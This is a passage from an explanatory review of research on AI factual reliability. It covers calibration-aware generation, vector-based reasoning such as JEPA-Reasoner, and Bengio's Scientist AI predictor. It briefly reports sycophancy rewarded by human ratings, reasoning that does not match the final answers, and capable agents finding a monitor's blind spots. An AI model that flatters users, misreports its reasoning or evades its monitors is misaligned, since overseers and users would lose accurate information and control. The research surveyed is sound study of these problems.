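Adolphs and colleagues tested the reply model by giving it a false sentence, which said that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The chatbot replied, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks." The reply model had always received the correct sentence in training, so it had not been trained to reject false ones.

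The team tried to correct this by sometimes giving the reply model an unrelated sentence in training, along with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the sentence was to be the right one. Lowering the score from 10 to 0 reduced the replies' word overlap with the supplied sentence from 66.8% to 37.9%, but it also reduced their overlap with the correct sentence from 27.2% to 22.4%. Each test used the same score for every conversation, so the score couldn't show which sentences were wrong.

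A check between the two models could catch a false sentence while it is still short and explicit. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured the benefit of early checks in a chain of four language-model stages, where false figures gradually became part of a narrative. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points from the first stage to the last. The share of errors that survived was 42.2 percentage points lower with checks at every handover than with the same tools used only at the end.

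### Labelling the steps to trust

Calibration-aware generation (CAG), which Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Only Say What You Know*, estimates reliability separately for each step. It is meant for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer. The team prepared the training examples in four stages:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it as usual.
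2. A program splits each reasoning step into single claims and searches the web for evidence on each.
3. The step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" if it doesn't. Steps with nothing to check get a third label.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping material from reliable steps, softening or removing material from unreliable ones, and adding nothing new.

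The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. After training, it writes the labels itself without searching, so each label is a prediction of what a search would find.

The same network reads its own labels and has learned to leave out doubtful material; no separate program removes the unreliable steps. To test whether the labels affect the answer, Luo and colleagues changed some at random. Answers became longer when unreliable steps were relabeled "reliable" and shorter when reliable steps were relabeled "unreliable".

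Thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. At 0.4, a step with five claims counts as reliable even if three of them lack support. The team justifies having a threshold with the k/(1 + k) rule from the earlier abstention calculation. A threshold of 0.4 corresponds to k = 2/3, which assumes that the harm from a false statement is only two thirds as large as the benefit from a true one. A medical chatbot would need a much higher threshold.

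### The gain in factuality and the cost in completeness

Luo and colleagues tested five models on five sets of questions that need long answers. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that web evidence supports. Recall measures completeness:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

where S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is the median number in various models' answers to questions of that kind.

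| Model | Precision before | Precision with CAG | Recall before | Recall with CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points in every model. Recall fell in the Qwen models and rose in the Llama models. Llama's recall also rose with two other training methods that used no labels, so the labels probably don't explain that increase.

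The recall figures may understate what readers lose. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall doesn't count supported claims beyond K. If K is 10, cutting an answer from 20 supported claims to 10 leaves its recall at 100%.

Part of the improvement came from imitating GPT-5's shorter answers. On a score that combines precision and recall, Qwen3-14B gained 5.6 points with the full method and 2.3 without the labels, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.3 and 6.3. The labels therefore added about 3 to 4 points. The same scoring method produced the training labels and graded the results, so any errors in it could favour CAG. But a rival method that used this score directly as a training reward did worse.

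CAG can remove a doubtful claim but can't supply the missing fact. On biographies, it raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the original model retrieved documents instead raised the score to 84.4, and using CAG with retrieval raised it to 86.5.

### Reasoning in vectors

JEPA-Reasoner (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2026) reasons in vectors, whereas K2R and CAG reason in words. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that learns to predict the vector representing some content instead of the content itself. One network, the Reasoner, produces a whole sequence of vectors, and a second, the Talker, turns the sequence into words.

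The Reasoner starts as an ordinary language model. In a second phase of training, it learns to predict the vector for the next part of the text. The penalty is 4(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the predicted vector and the right one. The network scales each vector it produces to length 1 and takes it as the next input. The team then trains the Talker while the Reasoner stays fixed. In symbols,

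rₜ = f(rₜ₋₁)

xₜ ~ g(rₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The first line means that each reasoning vector r depends only on the vectors before it. The second means that the Talker picks each word x using the reasoning and the words so far.

If an ordinary model computes that a puzzle took 30 minutes but outputs the token "40", that token becomes part of its input, and the rest of the calculation may use 40. In JEPA-Reasoner, the Talker could also output "40", but the later vectors would be the same as if it had output "30", because the first equation does not include x.

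This protection follows from the design, but it covers only errors in choosing words. A wrong vector still affects all the vectors after it. Liu and colleagues argue that scaling vectors to length 1 limits such errors, because two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. But vectors pointing in opposite directions are that far apart, so the limit allows a completely wrong result.

### The test of the protection

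The team tested robustness on sequences of symbols from an artificial grammar. They replaced up to 30% of the input symbols with wrong ones and had JEPA-Reasoner and an ordinary model of similar size continue the sequence. The table shows how often each model got each of the next four symbols right.

| Model and input | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, clean input | 92.3% | 91.8% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
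| JEPA-Reasoner, clean input | 91.9% | 74.1% | 57.2% | 66.5% |
| Ordinary model, 30% wrong | 64.0% | 54.4% | 40.1% | 45.2% |
| JEPA-Reasoner, 30% wrong | 60.6% | 49.2% | 42.0% | 48.7% |

JEPA-Reasoner kept a larger share of its original accuracy, but it started lower. Even with 30% of the symbols wrong, the ordinary model averaged 50.9% accuracy, against 50.1% for JEPA-Reasoner.

The test also didn't examine the claimed protection, because the wrong symbols were in the input, which the Reasoner reads, while the equations concern words that the Talker writes. A direct test would change a word halfway through each system's output and check whether the later reasoning still reached the right result.

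Another test added random noise to the vectors and compared JEPA-Reasoner with COCONUT, in which a single network reasons in vectors and then writes. JEPA-Reasoner was more accurate throughout, but the highest noise level lowered the accuracy of both by only about one percentage point, from 45.9% to 44.7% for JEPA-Reasoner and from 37.4% to 36.3% for COCONUT.

### The arithmetic scores

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. JEPA-Reasoner, which has 0.9 billion parameters, solved 51.9% of them with eight worked examples in the input. Meta reports 44.4% for its Llama 3.2 1B, which writes out its reasoning. The 7.5-point difference could come from training, because the two models had different training data and JEPA-Reasoner had further training on mathematical questions and answers.

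Training can easily make that much difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained the same Llama model to write out its reasoning on an expanded version of GSM8K, and it reached 59.4%. That is well above 51.9%, but the test conditions differed, so it doesn't show that written reasoning is better.

Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on the same data as JEPA-Reasoner, and that model solved only 20.8%. This closer comparison is better evidence for the design as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of separating reasoning from writing, because JEPA-Reasoner also reasoned in vectors and had a different training objective.

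In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division and got the opposite result. Their system, PLaT, has a planner that produces vectors and a separate decoder that turns them into text. The text is never fed back to the planner. They compared PLaT with written reasoning and with CODI, in which one network both reasons in vectors and writes the answer. All three started from the same models.

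| Starting model | Written reasoning | CODI | PLaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.3% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9% | 57.2% | 39.9% |

CODI did about as well as written reasoning, so reasoning in vectors doesn't by itself explain PLaT's low scores. One possible cause is that PLaT's decoder receives a single vector for each stretch of up to eight tokens and doesn't receive the question, so that vector has to encode every name and number in the stretch.

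PLaT was more competitive when it could make many attempts, though a separate method would still have to pick out the right one. With Llama 3.2 1B, at least one of 128 attempts was right on 80.6% of problems, compared with 72.4% for CODI and 93.2% for written reasoning.

These scores don't measure factual accuracy, because GSM8K problems supply their own numbers and the artificial grammar involves no facts. CAG's labels measure whether claims have support, but not whether the reasoning is valid, since a step can combine true claims into an invalid argument.

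### Answers that depart from the reasoning

The Talker can also write something that the vectors don't contain. In one demonstration, the Reasoner's vectors represented a passage about Francis Bacon, and Liu and colleagues replaced the Talker's opening words with random characters. The Talker still wrote most of the passage correctly, but it said that "Richardson", instead of Bacon, had argued for the importance of natural philosophy. The random characters couldn't affect the reasoning, but they did affect later words, and a reader would see only the wrong name.

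An answer can also contradict the reasoning when one model writes both. *TrAC* (2026) gives an invented example in which the reasoning ends with x − 2 = 8, so x is 10, but the model answers 8. The paper's method detects this by adding "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning, having the model complete the sentence, and comparing the result with the original answer. A match shows only that the answer fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

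*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 pieces of reasoning that accompanied wrong numerical answers. In 434 (62%), the answer couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some models had stated a number before they began counting and then confirmed it. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so part of the mismatch may come from what the summary left out.

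### Vectors that people cannot read

K2R writes its knowledge as a sentence, so anyone can read it and spot errors, such as a claim that huskies deliver coffee. JEPA-Reasoner's reasoning is a list of vectors, which users can read only as the Talker's text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered some of the content of the vectors in COCONUT and CODI by listing the ten words or numbers closest to each one. For a problem that asks how long it takes to do three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, the lists for COCONUT included 30, 40 and 70, the correct intermediate results and total. When the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, the researchers found the expected steps in 65% to 93% of cases. With another method, which didn't need the expected steps in advance, they could recover and verify the reasoning behind most correct answers but only a minority of wrong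 ones, where an explanation is needed most.

On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the vector steps. With matched training, reasoning in vectors scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing COCONUT's vectors had little effect on its answers. Neither study tested JEPA-Reasoner, but they show that a vector labelled as a reasoning step may not affect the answer.

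### Reasoning that adds factual errors

Reasoning can help a model recall facts as well as do arithmetic, where each step can follow from the numbers in the question. The answer to a question such as which country administers Christmas Island can't be derived this way, so the model has to recall it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning brings out facts that models otherwise almost never produce, even for questions that need only one fact. But if the model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

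Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) measured both effects in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* by running Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
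| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Reasoning helped overall, but for Qwen3-8B it made nearly two correct answers wrong for every three wrong answers it corrected. One model answered "Australia" to the Christmas Island question when it replied directly, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Models choose words partly at random, so some answers would also have changed between two runs without reasoning.

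Longer reasoning can also make a model abstain less often. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5-mini's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA rose by over 15% as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Across the models tested, such increases came mainly from attempts at questions the models had left unanswered when they reasoned less. Grok-3 mini's ratio instead fell by over 12%.

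Wang, Zheng and colleagues changed the training to discourage harmful reasoning. They used GRPO, the method described earlier that scores each attempt against the others, but had the model answer each question six times with reasoning and twice without. Suppose both direct answers are right and only three of the six reasoned ones are. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, each right attempt scores about +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The scores of the reasoned attempts then add up to less than zero, whereas they would add up to exactly zero in a group of only those six.

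This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of factual questions from 27.6% to 29.6%. Ordinary GRPO on the same training questions reached 27.9%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 5.8%, probably because the model had never learned most of those facts.

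## Scientist AI, a proposal to separate what is true from what people say

K2R and JEPA-Reasoner separate reasoning from wording, but they still learn from text in which true and false sentences look alike. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a Scientist AI that would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of the probability that somebody would write it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described a first version. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system.

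The project's main aim is to prevent AI systems from pursuing harmful goals that nobody chose. Factual reliability matters because people could use Scientist AI to check actions proposed by other AI systems, and a checker that misreports risks would be useless.

### Why imitation and approval lead to false statements

A model trained to continue human text estimates what a person would write, and people write false things for many reasons. A football pundit may sound less certain than he is to protect his reputation, while a newcomer may be sure that the team with a star player will win. A model that imitates them reproduces both errors. Adding "only make true statements" to the instructions doesn't solve this, because people told to tell the truth still lie and make mistakes.

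Developers then usually train the model on human ratings. Agreeing with a user's mistake can earn a better rating than correcting it, so this training can reward false statements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the result as a model trained to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

A predictor whose training never depends on how people react has no such incentive. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to the laws of physics, which favour no outcome over another. A predictor without goals can still be wrong, though. The invented birthday of an obscure engineer comes from missing knowledge, which removing goals doesn't supply. At best, the predictor gives every candidate date a low probability.

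### The 2025 version: a world model and an inference machine

The world model proposes theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. It weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it explains the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(theory) is the prior, the weight a theory has before any data, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

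The inference machine answers a question by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories about a drug are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but one gives a 2% chance of liver damage and the other 40%. The average is 21%. A model that used only the first theory would give 2%.

The world model and the inference machine are separate because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate unlimited practice examples for the inference machine, much as a Go program can play against itself. But programmers already know the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has worked less well when a system must learn the rules. Errors in the theories can also carry over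 into the practice examples.

### The 2026 version: a predictor of statements

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give most of the work to one component, the Predictor. It takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here D is the training data. The right-hand side is the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the data by the rules of probability.

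For harder questions, an Explainer proposes statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. Only the Predictor estimates whether they are true, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. A separate program can withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

### A statement and a report of it

Before training, another program would rewrite the data so that a claim looks different from a record that someone made the claim. The sentence "The Earth is flat" could appear in two forms:

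| Form | Example | Status during training |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A forum user wrote in 2025: "The Earth is flat" | Observed, because the user did write it |
| Statement | The Earth is flat | Not observed, so the Predictor estimates its probability |

Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved results enter the data as plain statements about the world. Everything else, including claims in scientific papers, becomes a report of what a source contains, with its author, place and date. The distinction resembles the one between being correct and being grounded in a source.

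Few verified facts are available on subjects such as history or psychology, so the Predictor would get little direct training on plain statements about them. The design therefore requires that whenever the system explains a report, the reported claim is among the possible causes. To explain the forum post, the Predictor has to give a probability for "The Earth is flat", along with alternatives such as "The user belongs to a group that shares this belief".

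Suppose a flat Earth and a round Earth start out equally probable. The group's beliefs explain its posts, so the posts are equally likely whichever shape the Earth is. Then a measurement gives a result that has a probability of 0.9 if the Earth is round and 0.001 if it is flat. The probability of a flat Earth falls to 0.001/0.901, or about 0.1%, and a thousand more posts from the group wouldn't change it.

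Without measurements, the system's conclusions depend on how it judges its sources. As with web pages, agreement among writers adds little evidence if they copied one another. Authors and dates may help the system detect copying, but nobody tells it which writers copied.

Marking reports could also help against planted web pages. Germain's hot-dog ranking would be recorded as something one journalist wrote about himself, and a hidden instruction as words that appear on a page. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, because an attacker could still corrupt much of the training data or cause the program that marks it to make mistakes. They list requirements for that program but don't provide a finished algorithm.

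### The mathematical claims and their assumptions

The 2026 paper requires a training penalty J that is lowest when the Predictor matches the posterior, not when it matches the text that people write:

J(Q) = 0 only if Q(y | x) = P(y | x, D) for every question

Perfect training would then produce the best estimate of what is true, given the data and the prior. This is a requirement for a future system, and the paper doesn't prove that any particular penalty meets it. The 2025 paper cites existing training methods with a suitable optimum, but researchers had tried them only on short theories in narrow fields.

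The paper also proves that the share of users' questions that get an overconfident answer approaches zero as training continues. With a tolerance of 0.1, an answer is overconfident if the Predictor gives more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Every such answer is more than 5 percentage points away from the posterior, so the result follows mostly from the paper's assumption that errors of any fixed size become rare with enough training.

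Getting from the posterior to the truth requires further assumptions:

- The system can express at least one theory that describes the world correctly.
- The data eventually contain enough information to identify that theory.
- The program that marks the data doesn't label false claims as verified facts.
- The Predictor learns the intended meaning of each statement.

With limited data, the posterior itself can assign high probability to a false claim. If every source repeats an error and no measurement contradicts it, even a perfectly trained Predictor may repeat it.

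A separate theorem concerns danger. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even after filtering, would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group untrained networks by penalty, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

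To keep C small, developers must never train or select a Predictor based on what happens after they release its answers. Otherwise they might favour a Predictor whose published forecasts make events easier to predict.

To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. A particular large-scale harm would occur only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. But a network that fails to recognise one form of manipulation may miss it in every conversation, so the errors may not be independent. The theorem doesn't need independence, but without it R could be much larger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice.

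The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so even a very low bound would be weak evidence of how often the Predictor gets ordinary facts right.

### Asking about truths that nobody labelled

Suppose people label a million statements as true or false and get them all right. A network could learn to predict which statements are true, or which statements people would call true. Both rules fit the labels perfectly because they differ only on statements people get wrong, so the labels can't show which rule the network has learned.

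In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center described the general problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to make a model's answers reflect the information in its network, even when nobody can label the right answers.

Bengio's solution is to name each unobserved fact with a sentence. The variable's meaning then comes from language instead of the labelled examples used in many statistical models, and a network that has learned a language can interpret sentences it has never encountered. A plain statement also has to fit its paraphrases and translations, related measurements and the statements that contradict it. According to the 2026 paper, a network that gave the sentence a different, hidden meaning would need a more complicated explanation of the data, which training would penalise.

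This argument is weakest where measurements are rare. Suppose the network came to treat "X" as meaning "experts accept X". That reading might predict what people write even better than the truth does, and it would still fit after the text was translated or paraphrased. Measurements would often reveal the difference in physics, but less often in history or politics. When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that meanings would drift in this way, and he proposed testing for it.

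He also doesn't claim a full solution. The Predictor can label a statement true, false or unknown, depending on whether its probability is close to 1, close to 0 or in between. It might answer "unknown" even when its network contains the answer. But with enough data and training, its confident answers should be right if the truth follows from the data.

The answers to most questions don't follow from the data, so Bengio would ask about the probability itself. Whether a flood will happen next year is uncertain, but the statement "given this data, the probability of a flood is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false.

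A safety monitor can block an action when the answer is "unknown". That answer is less helpful to someone who needs a fact, and AWS's checker showed how much such caution can reduce a system's usefulness.

The 2026 paper still describes the problem as only partly solved, because a network may contain information that it can't express in sentences.

### Learning about causes without acting

One objection is that a system can't learn what causes what by studying fixed data. For example, people who take a medicine may be sicker than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can make a useful medicine look harmful. Scientists run experiments to avoid this problem.

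According to the 2025 paper, choosing an experiment requires only predictions. The system estimates how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about the theories, people carry out the chosen one, and the results are added to the data. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under one and 10% under the other. Whatever the result, the probability of one theory rises to 90%, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If both theories predicted the same result, the experiment would not reduce the uncertainty.

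So people or other software can take the actions, but learning may be slower. The Predictor can use a new result as context for a question, but its weights can't change until a later round of training. If it trained continuously on the results of its own actions, its training would again depend on consequences, which the design doesn't allow.

### Keeping up with other systems

Scientist AI might also lag behind agents trained to achieve goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he didn't expect Scientist AI to cost much more to train, because it can use the same raw text, network designs and most of the same methods. The 2026 paper says that an ordinary language model's predictions can, in principle, be recovered from a good Predictor, but the paper doesn't test this.

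Using Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the computing power needed, because developers would have to train two models. Bengio thinks a monitor could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. The 2025 paper, however, says a monitor must be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a stronger agent might find the monitor's blind spots. These claims are consistent only if capability here means skill at predicting harm.

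LawZero also plans to build an agent by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a goal safely. Bengio said this would probably need as much computing power as the leading models, which his nonprofit can't afford.

### Approximate probabilities

Calculating the posterior exactly is impossible in practice. To find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, a system has to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The network therefore learns an approximation that should improve with more computing power.

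A user can allow for the Predictor's error if its maximum size is known. If the Predictor gives 95% and is off by at most 3 points, the posterior is between 92% and 98%. But someone has to establish that limit, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring this kind of error to future work.

The system can also miss a good theory. The 2025 paper compares the search to looking for mountains with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. Starting with all existing scientific theories would help, but nothing would show whether the search had missed a better one. An error estimate based only on the theories it had found might then be too low.

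### Explanations that may not match the answer

An explanation can read well without supporting the probability attached to it. When Scientist AI uses the Explainer, it computes the answer from the Predictor's probabilities for the statements in the explanation. Suppose an argument has three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, each given that the earlier steps are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, however persuasive the wording is. Training also penalises probabilities that contradict each other.

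But the Predictor can answer directly, without an explanation. According to the 2025 paper, such answers will often be more precise, but people won't be able to interpret them fully. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards may not describe how the network arrived at its answer. Researchers could test an explanation by changing the probability of one of its steps and checking whether the answer changes, much as Luo and colleagues did with reliability labels.

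### No test of factual reliability at scale

None of this work tests factual reliability at scale. The 2025 and 2026 papers are theoretical, and neither reports any prototype's accuracy on factual questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, held before the 2026 paper came out, Bengio said the team still had to show in small or fine-tuned models that honesty improves without a loss of ability. He planned to build a rough early version, though he said the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core parts of the system.

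The 2026 paper suggests some tests, such as comparing the Predictor's answers about "X" with its answers about "someone wrote X", and checking whether its answers stay the same when a question is reworded or translated. For a more direct test, researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text, with reports marked as reports for only one of them. They could then ask both models about popular errors that measurements have disproved, leaving those measurements out of the verified facts. If marking reports works as intended, the model trained with the marks should repeat fewer errors.
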